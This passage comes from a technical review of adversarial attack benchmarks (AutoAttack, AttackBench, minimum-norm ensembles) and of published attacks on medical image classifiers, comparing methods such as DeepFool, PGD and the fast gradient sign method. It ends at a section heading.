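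The second loss addresses the vanishing gradients described earlier. It divides the difference between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 can reduce the gradient of cross-entropy to zero, but it doesn't change this ratio. The ratio needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four, so the standard AutoAttack can't run unmodified on a classifier with only two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "normal".

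Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

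AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one perturbation size, ε. It doesn't measure how far each image is from the decision boundary, or how much a better attack could lower the result. The choice of ε can also change which defence looks best. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes in the L2 norm, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

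### How AttackBench equalises the budget

AttackBench tests attacks rather than defences. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries and the original code. They ran these against five CIFAR-10 networks on the whole test set, and ran a smaller selection against four ImageNet networks.

Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes equally. The benchmark wraps the network in code that counts these passes. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running without making further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, whatever the attack returns.

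Running a fixed-budget attack at a single ε doesn't give a minimum distance, so AttackBench searches for the smallest ε that works on each image, starting from 1/255 in the L-infinity norm and from 1 in the L2 norm. Suppose an attack succeeds on an image once ε reaches 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, the search fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. It then repeatedly halves the interval, trying 6, 5, 5.5 and so on, and reaches 5.31 on the tenth attempt. PGD therefore gets about 200 passes at each ε. The single-step attacks use about 40 forward and 20 backward passes in total, which suggests 20 attempts per image.

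### The optimality score

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against perturbation size. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner, leaving a smaller area beneath it. They compare this area with that of an ideal attack, which they construct by taking the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image:

score = (box − area for this attack) / (box − area for the ideal attack).

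The area of the box is the clean accuracy multiplied by ε₀, the perturbation size at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero. An attack scores 100% if it matches the ideal attack on every image, and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels all five images from the first section, and the best known perturbations have sizes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. Then ε₀ and the area of the box are both 1.5. The area under each curve equals the average perturbation size, with anything above 1.5 counted as 1.5.

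| Attack | Sizes found | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Twice as long on every image | 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.8, 3.0 | 0.92 | 67% |
| Three times as long | 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 2.7, 4.5 | 1.08 | 49% |
| Finds nothing | none | 1.50 | 0% |

Scores are useful for ranking attacks on the same network, but they don't convert directly into perturbation sizes. A score of 67% doesn't always mean perturbations of twice the ideal length, because one very robust image enlarges the box for all of them. If the hardest image needed a perturbation of 3.0 instead of 1.5, the attack in the second row would score 83%. Scores also depend on which attacks are in the benchmark, since a new attack that found smaller perturbations could lower every existing score.

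### Results on CIFAR-10

The table lists each attack's average score over the five networks. In the L2 norm, the single-step attack follows the gradient instead of its sign.

| Norm | Attack | Score | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | 1,996 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 40.6% | 511 |
| L2 | Single gradient step | 37.9% | 61 |
| L-infinity | APGD | 97.5% | 1,530 |
| L-infinity | Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 1,988 |
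| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign method | 62.9% | 60 |
| L-infinity | DeepFool | 46.8% | 257 |

DeepFool does only slightly better than a single-step attack in the L2 norm, which it was designed to minimise, and clearly worse in the L-infinity norm. Repeating the signed gradient step, as the basic iterative method does, raises the score from 62.9% to 94.6%.

However, four of the five networks have defences, and the average obscures large differences between them. One has a certified defence, which means it was trained in a way that supports mathematical guarantees of robustness. Two had adversarial training, one with extra computer-generated images and the other with a method that trained it to be less confident about perturbed images. The fourth keeps only the largest activations in each layer (k-winners-take-all), which makes its gradients change abruptly as the pixels change.

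| Network | DeepFool, L2 | Single step, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity | Signed step, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2% | 44.3% | 67.0% | 56.2% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 45.6% | 79.5% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training, generated images | 50.0% | 36.0% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial training, lower confidence | 27.1% | 25.6% | 27.0% | 62.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.9% | 37.8% | 0.9% | 51.8% |

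On the undefended network, DeepFool performs best in both norms. Its low L-infinity average comes mainly from the last two networks. Without them, it would average 68.7%, slightly above the signed step's 66.9%.

DeepFool changed the label of every image on the k-winners-take-all network in the L2 test, so its score of 0.9% means that its perturbations were far too large. The likely cause is that DeepFool divides the gap between class scores by the length of the gradient, so a misleadingly small gradient makes the move much too long. The single step avoids this problem because it uses only the gradient's direction and sets its size by searching over ε. FAB relies on a linear estimate similar to DeepFool's and scored 1.2% on this network in the L2 norm. Croce and Hein had seen the same weakness in their own test of k-winners-take-all, where FAB left accuracy at 79.3% while Square Attack, which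 needs no gradients, cut it to 20.4%.

### Comparison with the 2015 result

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded in 2015 that DeepFool reliably estimated minimal perturbations and outperformed earlier attacks. In AttackBench, it still beats the single-step fast gradient sign method on an undefended network, the kind they tested, but by a much smaller margin than they found.

Two changes help the single-step attack. It now gets its own ε for each image, and in the L2 norm it no longer uses the sign of the gradient. The defended networks lower DeepFool's average further. AttackBench doesn't show what happened to the gap on ImageNet, where it was widest in 2015, because Cinà and colleagues list only the five best attacks per norm for that dataset and DeepFool isn't among them.

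DeepFool's claim to reliability is less well supported than its advantage over the single-step attack. Even on the undefended network, DeepFool scored 67.2% in the L2 norm, against 98.0% for DDN.

### The same attack in different libraries

Part of DeepFool's apparent cost comes from the software. The table averages three versions of the L2 attack over the five networks.

| Version of DeepFool | Score | Images whose label changed | Passes per image |
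|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 40.7% | 92.5% | 32 |
| Foolbox | 40.6% | 98.6% | 511 |
| ART | 32.3% | 84.9% | 1,610 |

The original code matches Foolbox's score with a sixteenth of the passes. It also uses about half as many passes as the single-step attack needs for its search over ε. Foolbox's average is high mostly because it used 1,995 passes on the certified network, compared with 101 to 181 on the others. ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) reached the 2,000-pass limit on three networks, so the limit may have stopped it early.

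Default settings can matter even more. APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the L1 norm with its original code but about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which uses up the passes before the search reaches small values of ε. On ImageNet in the L2 norm, the original APGD scored 36.2%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which has a different default loss, scored 95.9%. AttackBench tests default settings under a cap on passes, and a user could change both, so neither result proves that the code is wrong.

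Some problems are bugs. TorchAttacks' DeepFool, for example, crashes on a batch if a label equals the number of classes. The benchmark's scores also have a problem. TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended network and succeeded on only 5.2% of the images, yet the benchmark gives it an L2 score of 66.2%. By the published formula, an attack that finds no perturbations should score zero. Scores for attacks that mostly failed are therefore unreliable. This should matter little for Foolbox's DeepFool and the single-step attack, which changed nearly every label.

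### Combining minimum-norm attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so combining several should give a better estimate. Scionis and colleagues developed a way to do this in July 2026. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN, ALMA and a new version of APGD that shrinks its own ε. An algorithm allocated a fixed number of passes in steps. At each step, it chose the attack, random restart or target class that raised the optimality score most per extra pass.

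The ensembles were limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Their attacks were chosen using 17 robust networks, and the result was tested on 13 others. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a user can start with 4,000 passes and continue only if the result is unclear.

| Comparison on the 13 test networks, 12,000 passes | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality score at least as high as AutoAttack's | 12 | 10 |
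| Robust accuracy at the usual ε at least as low as AutoAttack's | 13 | 5 |
| Average difference in robust accuracy | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

The L2 result is more convincing than the L-infinity result. Even with 4,000 passes, the ensemble reduced robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 networks. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the largest ensemble left 15.5%. In the L-infinity norm, the two are nearly equal, and AutoAttack is slightly ahead at the ε for which it was run.

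The optimality comparison slightly favours the ensembles because Scionis and colleagues defined the ideal attack from their own pool and had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by linear interpolation between ten values of ε. The comparison at a single ε has neither problem.

In the L2 tests, AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 passes per image depending on the network, with the most on robust networks. The 4,000-pass ensemble used fewer passes than AutoAttack on seven of the 13 networks and more on the other six, but it gives a distance for every image, whereas AutoAttack gives a single accuracy.

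All of the L2 ensembles include ALMA, although its AttackBench average is only 76%, and none includes DDN, the best single L2 attack in AttackBench. However good an attack is alone, it adds little to an ensemble if it succeeds on the same images as the others.

The pool doesn't include DeepFool or SuperDeepFool, and AttackBench doesn't include SuperDeepFool, so neither study can confirm the figures that SuperDeepFool's developers reported. The developers also tried SuperDeepFool inside AutoAttack in place of targeted APGD. On six robust CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the number of gradient computations by a factor of 1.3 to 2.9, while robust accuracy ranged from 4.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

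### Choosing an attack

AutoAttack is the natural starting point for testing a claim that a network is robust at a stated ε. Its Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that merely hides them. The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues can't do this reliably because every attack in their pool uses gradients. A network with fewer than four classes needs a modified version of AutoAttack.

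Measuring the distance to the boundary calls for a minimum-norm attack. DDN is a good single choice in the L2 norm, as is APGD with a search over ε in the L-infinity norm. The 4,000-pass ensemble is worth the extra computation when small differences between robust networks matter.

DeepFool suits quick, rough estimates on undefended networks, where the original code needed only 28 passes per image. A trust-region attack, which limits each step to a region where its local approximation should hold, also needed relatively few passes (81) and scored 87.6% on the undefended network in the L2 norm, compared with DeepFool's 67.2%. The fast gradient sign method remains useful where even 28 passes are too many, such as when generating examples throughout training, because with a fixed ε it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

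## From 2018: attacks on biomedical classifiers with full access

Medical researchers began to publish attacks on medical image classifiers in 2018. Most used PGD or the fast gradient sign method with a fixed perturbation budget, and most attacked undefended networks. These networks had usually been trained on ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on medical images.

### Fundus photographs, chest X-rays and skin images

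Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, fine-tuned separate ResNet-50 networks to check fundus photographs for diabetic eye disease severe enough for a referral, chest X-rays for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and dermoscopy images for melanoma. They ran PGD for 20 iterations with an ε of 0.02, which is about five grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

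They also tried adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that each cover part of an image and work on many different images. As a control, they used patches made from ordinary medical images that the network had classified with the most confidence. To test attacks with limited access to the target network, they computed each attack on a separately trained ResNet-50 and applied the result to the target.

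The table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random diseased image a higher disease score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Input | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
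| PGD, full access | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| PGD, limited access | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Adversarial patch, full access | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) | 0.0% (0.000) |
| Adversarial patch, limited access | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

With full access, PGD made the networks misclassify every image in every task, with an average confidence of 100% in the wrong labels. The team tried only one limit on perturbation size, and the attack always succeeded, so the experiment can't show which classifier was easiest to attack or how small the limit could have been.

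PGD reaches an AUROC of 0, far worse than guessing, by using each image's correct label to push the score the other way, so that diseased images look healthy and healthy ones look diseased. Someone with a reason to cheat would usually want errors in only one direction. For example, Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dermatologist who makes benign lesions look malignant so that an insurer's software approves unnecessary surgery.

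Accuracy needs to be reported with a second measure, as the ordinary patch on chest X-rays shows. The network's accuracy was still 92.1%, but its AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing. This can happen when most of the test images are healthy, because a network that calls nearly every image normal is then usually right.

### Ten attacks on chest X-rays

A few months later, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten attacks, including DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. They trained two large networks from scratch to separate X-rays with any of 14 diseases from those with no finding, using ChestX-ray14, the collection of 112,120 X-rays that Finlayson's team had also used. Each network had two versions, one with max-pooling and one with average-pooling, which keeps the mean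 of each small region instead of the largest value. The test set had 200 X-rays, 93 of them with a disease.

| Network and pooling | Unaltered | Signed step | DeepFool | Gaussian blur | Random noise | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2, max | 70% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 32% | 70% |
| NASNet-Large, max | 73% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 30% | 73% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, average | 71% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 14% | 71% |
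| NASNet-Large, average | 72% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 48% | 72% |

PGD, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS also reduced accuracy to 0% on all four. The signed step did as well as the others because the team used Foolbox, which searches for the smallest change that works on each image instead of using a fixed ε. They report no perturbation sizes, so readers can't tell which attack changed the images least. The classifiers were also weak before any attack, since always answering "no finding" would have been right for 53.5% of the test set.

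After a successful attack on a diseased X-ray, the networks' confidence was about 50% to 55%, compared with the 100% that Finlayson's team saw. It was lower because a search for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where the two scores are nearly equal, while PGD uses its whole budget to raise confidence in the wrong answer as far as possible.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues conclude that attacks without gradients almost always failed. Their results for Gaussian blur contradict this, although people could easily see the blur. The single-pixel attack failed completely, perhaps because each pixel in a grey image has only one value to change.

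### Amplitude, iterations and the size of the training set

Neither 2018 study varied the attack conditions much. Kovalev and Voynov (2019) varied them on a much larger scale in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, using 605,080 chest X-rays and 317,000 histology images. The X-rays came from a screening programme in a city of two million people. Kovalev and Voynov count 13 datasets but describe eight classification tasks, so the other five datasets are probably the breast tissue subsets they used to test the effect of training-set size.

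| Task | Images | Accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, age 20–35 or 50–70 | 200,000 | 98% |
| Chest X-ray, three age groups | 550,080 | 83% |
| Aorta on X-ray, rotated or normal | 27,000 | 78% |
| Chest X-ray, tuberculosis or normal | 28,000 | 82% |
| Ovary tissue, tumour or normal | 96,000 | 92% |
| Thyroid tissue, tumour or normal | 96,000 | 94% |
| Ovary and thyroid tissue, four classes | 192,000 | 91% |
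| Breast tissue, tumour or normal | 125,000 | 97% |

Some of the large image totals come from small samples. The ovary and thyroid images are tiles cut from the slides of only 46 patients, and the 14,000 tuberculosis X-rays are altered copies of 1,369 originals. Two of the tasks are to predict the age of a healthy person, which tests the attack but isn't a diagnosis.

Kovalev and Voynov trained an Inception-v3 for each task and attacked it with a form of PGD at ten amplitudes (values of ε) from 0.02 to 0.20. They counted only errors that the attack had caused. They published the success rates as curves, which show five patterns:

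- **Amplitude.** A larger ε raised the success rate on seven of the eight tasks. On the aorta images, it tended to fall.
- **Image type.** Success on histology images depended less on the amplitude than success on X-rays did.
- **Iterations.** More iterations raised the success rate until it levelled off. Six tasks seemed to reach this plateau, and two were still climbing.
- **Confidence.** The attack succeeded far less often on images that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence, especially on ovary tissue and the four-class task.
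- **Training-set size.** The team trained the breast tissue network again and again on larger and larger samples and attacked it each time. They had expected the success rate to depend on the number of training images, but found no such effect.

A better attack might have removed some of these patterns. The published formula moves the image along the gradient of the network's output for the predicted class, using a fixed step size and without taking the gradient's sign. If that output is the softmax probability p, then with two classes its gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the predicted class's score lead over the other class. This factor is 0.16 at p = 0.8 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. An image at p = 0.99 therefore has to lose 3.3 times as much lead as one at p = 0.8 before its class changes, but its first steps are 16 times shorter.

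Kovalev and Voynov suggest that images classified with high confidence lie further inside their class's region, which is probably also true. Taking the gradient's sign would have avoided the short steps. Short steps could also explain why amplitude mattered less for histology, because raising the limit has no effect on an image whose perturbation never reaches it. For the aorta, the team suggests that large moves instead carried the image past the region with the wrong label.

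Training-set size had no observed effect, which is useful evidence against the common explanation that medical classifiers are vulnerable because labelled images are scarce. However, the result comes from one type of tissue and one network, and the attack was weak on images the network classified confidently, which could have hidden a modest effect.

### Do medical classifiers fail at smaller perturbations?

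Kovalev and Voynov's smallest amplitude, 0.02, matched Finlayson's only budget. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, started far lower, testing budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. They repeated Finlayson's three tasks with new ResNet-50 networks and ran four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method with 40 steps, and PGD and an L-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with 20 steps each. The table shows accuracy at ε = 1/255.

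| Attack | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| Signed step | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

One grey level was therefore enough for the iterated attacks to defeat all three networks almost completely. The change may have been only half a grey level, because the team scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1 and doesn't state whether ε refers to that scale. The accuracies reported under attack also seem to exclude images the network had already misclassified. For dermoscopy, 29.98% matches 140 of the 467 images classified correctly before the attack, rather than a share of all 533. On that reading, accuracy under attack over the whole test set would be 26%.

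*Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) supports the finding for skin images. A PGD attack with an ε of 0.00125, about a third of a grey level, cut a ResNet-50's accuracy by 24% from 90.5%. The experiments used ε values of up to 0.32 for fundus photographs and chest X-rays but only 0.01 for skin, which suggests that the skin classifiers were the easiest to attack. In Ma's table, however, the dermoscopy classifier was the most resistant to the signed step, so vulnerability may depend more on the network and its training than on the part of the body.

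Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which they say often need a perturbation larger than 8/255. They took that figure from Kurakin and colleagues' work on ImageNet, where it applies to targeted attacks. Forcing a network with 1,000 classes to output one particular wrong label is harder than causing any error at all.

In the untargeted SuperDeepFool tests described earlier, however, half of the ImageNet photographs needed a root mean square change of about 0.06 grey levels or less to change the label given by an ordinary ResNet-50. Those tests measured the L2 norm. If the network is close to linear over such a short distance, the L-infinity figure might be up to about three times as large, which is still well under one grey level. The comparison isn't exact, because Ma's team looked for the change that defeats over 99% of images, and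 a median doesn't measure how resistant the hardest photographs are. Even so, it shows that their evidence doesn't establish a gap in vulnerability between medical and natural images.

Their own test with more classes makes the gap less likely. They trained two more chest X-ray networks, one with "mass" as a third class and another that also had "nodule" as a fourth, and attacked all three at ε = 0.3/255.

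| Classes | No attack | Signed step | Basic iterative method | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.0% | 16.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 84.3% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Accuracy under attack mostly fell as the number of classes rose, as expected when an image has more decision boundaries around it. By that reasoning, an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes should be easier to attack than a medical one with two, unless something else about medical classifiers offsets the effect of having fewer classes.

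The two-class chest network is also a poor basis for comparison. Ma's team reports that its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was only 61% before any attack, although its accuracy was 94%, so it probably classified most X-rays as normal. Later reviews still repeat the conclusion without a new comparison. For example, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) does so for eye images. A fair test would use the same type of network, attack and definition of success for both kinds of image.

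### Two proposed causes

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons why medical classifiers might be more vulnerable. One is that biological texture makes the network respond to large areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change most affects the loss, and found that the marked areas were larger in some medical images than in natural ones. They call this only a partial answer, since natural images can have complex textures too. Their evidence is a few example images. Under an L-infinity limit, how much a small perturbation can raise the loss depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels, which a map of high-gradient areas doesn't give.

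They favour the explanation that a network designed for 1,000 classes of photograph is too large for a simple medical task. As evidence, they report that medical images produced much simpler patterns than photographs did partway through the ResNet-50. They also found that the loss rose far more steeply around medical images than around photographs when they moved the image by up to 8/255 in two directions, one from the network's own gradient and one from the gradients of separately trained networks.

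The steep loss is evidence of vulnerability, but it restates the finding more than it explains it, because a steep loss is one that a small perturbation can raise. The team didn't train smaller networks on the same images, which they would have needed to do to show that network size is the cause.

In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned three networks of different sizes on 1,300 dermoscopy images in ten classes. Under a mixture of attacks, the compact MobileNet lost the most accuracy, falling from 80% to 56%, while the much deeper Inception-v4 fell from 81% to 63% and Inception-v3 from 71% to 64%. They computed the perturbations on separately trained networks, so these figures depend partly on how well the attacks transfer between networks, and a full-access test might have ranked the three differently.

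*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a May 2026 study of malaria microscopy, lists further proposed explanations: medical images are highly standardised, the object and its background look alike, and labelled examples are scarce. Kovalev and Voynov's result is slight evidence against the last explanation. The others still need to be tested in an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

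### Mammograms and other small tests

The first attack on a mammogram classifier, described in *Practical Fast Gradient Sign Attack against Mammographic Image Classifier* (Yilmaz, 2020), used only 100 images from a public database, 70 from healthy people and 30 from cancer patients. Yilmaz trained a small convolutional network on 90 of the images and tested it on the other ten. Its accuracy was 70%, the same as it would get on the full set by labelling every image healthy.

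The attack used the fast gradient sign method with ε from 0.01 to 0.1, and then higher. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, summarise the result as a fall in accuracy of up to 30%, with a structural similarity below 0.2. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and is 1 for identical images. A score below 0.2 means that anyone could see the damage. There were ten test images, so a fall of 30 percentage points is three mammograms. The experiment shows that the method runs on mammograms, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how vulnerable a mammogram classifier is.

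Apostolidis and Papakostas list several other studies of the same method. In COVID-19 detection from X-rays and CT scans, it lowered the accuracy of a VGG-16 by up to 90% and that of an Inception-v3 by up to 63%. On a set of lung images it lowered accuracy by 36%, while changing a single pixel lowered it by only 2% to 3%. The single-pixel attack had also failed on chest X-rays. These falls are maxima, and the summary doesn't give the ε behind each one, so they can't be used to rank networks or image types. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, from 2023, tested a VGG-16 on mammograms, lung CT and MRI, and the network's accuracy fell on all three as ε grew.

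### Convolutional networks and vision transformers in pathology

Most of the networks described so far are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over the image. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues compared a convolutional ResNet with a vision transformer on two tasks. The first was to identify three subtypes of kidney cancer, with slides from 897 patients for training and 249 patients from another hospital for testing. The second was to distinguish two subtypes of stomach cancer, with 191 patients for training and 249 for testing.

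The table gives AUROC under PGD, with ε also in grey levels on the assumption that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| ε | Grey levels | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, transformer | Stomach, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

These are the smallest perturbation budgets in any of the medical studies, and the ResNet still failed. The transformer performed as well as the ResNet on unaltered slides, and its performance fell much less under attack. It was also significantly more robust on stomach cancer.

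The team then ran six attacks on 450 tiles from the kidney slides. They also tested BiT, a network similar to ResNet but with more parameters and pretraining, to check whether either difference explained the transformer's advantage. The table shows the success rates of three of the attacks.

| Attack | ε | ResNet | BiT | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed step | 0.0015 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 12.9% |
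| PGD | 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0015 | 48.7% | 56.9% | 13.3% |
| Signed step | 0.1 | 64.2% | 62.0% | 55.1% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| AutoAttack | 0.1 | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |

BiT did no better than ResNet, so extra parameters and pretraining alone don't explain why the transformer did. Like BiT, the transformer has more parameters than the ResNet, which weakens the idea that large networks are vulnerable because of their size. The transformer's gradients were consistently smaller, which fits the link between gradient size and vulnerability that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on natural images.

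At the smaller budget, the signed step did almost as well as PGD on every network. It took 0.08 seconds per tile on the ResNet, compared with 2.51 for PGD. The gradient presumably changes so little within half a grey level that recomputing it hardly helps.

The success rates at ε = 0.1 look surprisingly low, since a change of 25 grey levels should defeat any undefended network. This is probably because AutoAttack normally skips images that the network already gets wrong, so its success rate can't exceed the network's accuracy on unaltered tiles. Square Attack gave exactly the same three figures as AutoAttack at this ε, which suggests that both had reached that limit. If so, AutoAttack made each network misclassify every tile it had originally classified correctly. As a share of those tiles, its success at ε = 0.0015 was about 89% for ResNet, 98% for BiT and 24% for the transformer.

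Attacks succeeded three to seven times as often against the ResNet as against the transformer, and that gap held only at tiny perturbation budgets. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues nevertheless describe transformers as orders of magnitude more robust and recommend them for their inherent protection. In a blinded test, observers began to notice the perturbations at an ε of 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer, so a perturbation of 0.1 can fool the transformer without being noticed. Adversarial training also removed much of the transformer's advantage. After training on PGD examples, the ResNet kept an AUROC of 0.932 on kidney cancer at ε = 0.0015, compared with 0.906 for a transformer trained the same way.

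The transformer's protection must fail somewhere between the tested budgets of 0.0015 and 0.1, and an experiment on other kinds of image narrows that range. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, from 2026, attacked a ResNet50V2, an Inception-v3 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and fundus photographs. PGD and the basic iterative method, with ε between 0.001 and 0.01 (at most 2.6 grey levels), changed the labels of 93% to 100% of the images, so budgets this small were evidently enough to fool transformers as well.

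### Newer models and tasks

Pathologists increasingly use foundation models, which learn from millions of unlabeled slides and then serve as the basis for many different classifiers. Many of these models are vision transformers, which connect distant parts of an image. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, published in June 2026, points out that attackers can exploit these connections to make a small change in one place affect the whole image. The paper's own attacks are mainly perturbations that work across images and models.

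Attacks also work on software that judges image quality instead of making a diagnosis. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tests a model observer, a program that replaces a human reader when engineers choose a CT scanner's settings. The program decides whether a target is present in an image and where. The researchers trained five versions on 30,000 CT images and attacked them with a single gradient step. In their examples, an ε of 0.01 produced a wrong answer without a visible change, and attacks on the program's estimate of the target's location behaved similarly. An engineer who relied on such answers could choose the wrong radiation dose even if no patient's scan had been altered.

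All of these experiments look for the worst change within a size limit. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) instead measures how likely an error is among the possible changes near an image. It tests several common networks on MedMNIST v2, a collection of small medical image datasets. The two measures can differ greatly, as Szegedy and colleagues showed by comparing attacks with random noise on handwritten digits. Hospitals need the probability of an error to judge the risk from noisy scanners, and the worst case to judge the risk from tampering.

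### DeepFool on medical images

Very few biomedical studies have run DeepFool with full access to the classifier, and fewer have also run the fast gradient sign method on the same images. Asgari Taghanaki's team ran both on 200 chest X-rays, and each reduced accuracy to between 0% and 1%. Labib and colleagues ran their targeted version of DeepFool on dermoscopy images but did not compare it with the fast gradient sign method.

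*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* has the best recent comparison. Its nine classifiers had accuracies between 89% and 99% before the attack, and the researchers attacked only images the classifiers had labelled correctly. They ran DeepFool with its usual iteration limit and overshoot.

| Attack | Size limit | Share of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed step | ε from 0.001 to 0.01 | 71% |
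| PGD and basic iterative method | ε from 0.001 to 0.01 | 93% to 100% |
| DeepFool on ResNet50V2 and ViT-B16 | none | 99% |
| DeepFool on Inception-v3 | none | 62.6% |

DeepFool did better than the signed step on two types of network and worse on the third, Inception-v3. The researchers don't explain the worse result. The comparison was unfair even where DeepFool did better, because its perturbation could be as large as necessary, while the signed step's was limited to 0.01.

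The study doesn't report the size of DeepFool's perturbations, but it gives indirect evidence. The researchers added random noise to the attacked images to find how much noise would undo each attack. The best noise level for DeepFool was 0.01 on every network, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 for the other attacks, depending on the network and the images. They attribute the lower level to DeepFool's smaller perturbations. That is plausible, but an image just past the decision boundary is also easier to push back, whatever the size of the perturbation.

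On skin images, Paschali and colleagues also observed that the signed step spread its changes over the whole picture, while DeepFool's were more concentrated on the lesion, as expected from the two formulas. DeepFool's perturbations did much less damage than the signed step's when applied to separately trained networks, perhaps because a perturbation that barely crosses one network's boundary does not always reach another's. MobileNet's accuracy fell from 80% to between 67% and 73% with DeepFool, and to between 21% and 34% with the signed step.

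None of this reproduces the main result of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, that DeepFool needed smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method on natural images. The same may well hold for X-rays and tissue slides, but Curl and colleagues note that most work on medical images measures robustness mainly by the attack success rate, which doesn't reflect the size of the perturbation. Nearly every gradient attack succeeds on an undefended classifier if the perturbation is allowed to be large enough, so success rates barely distinguish DeepFool from other attacks. Publishing the L2 and L-infinity norms of the perturbations would make the comparison possible, and any study that runs both attacks already has the images needed to calculate them.

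## Attacks on biomedical classifiers with limited access

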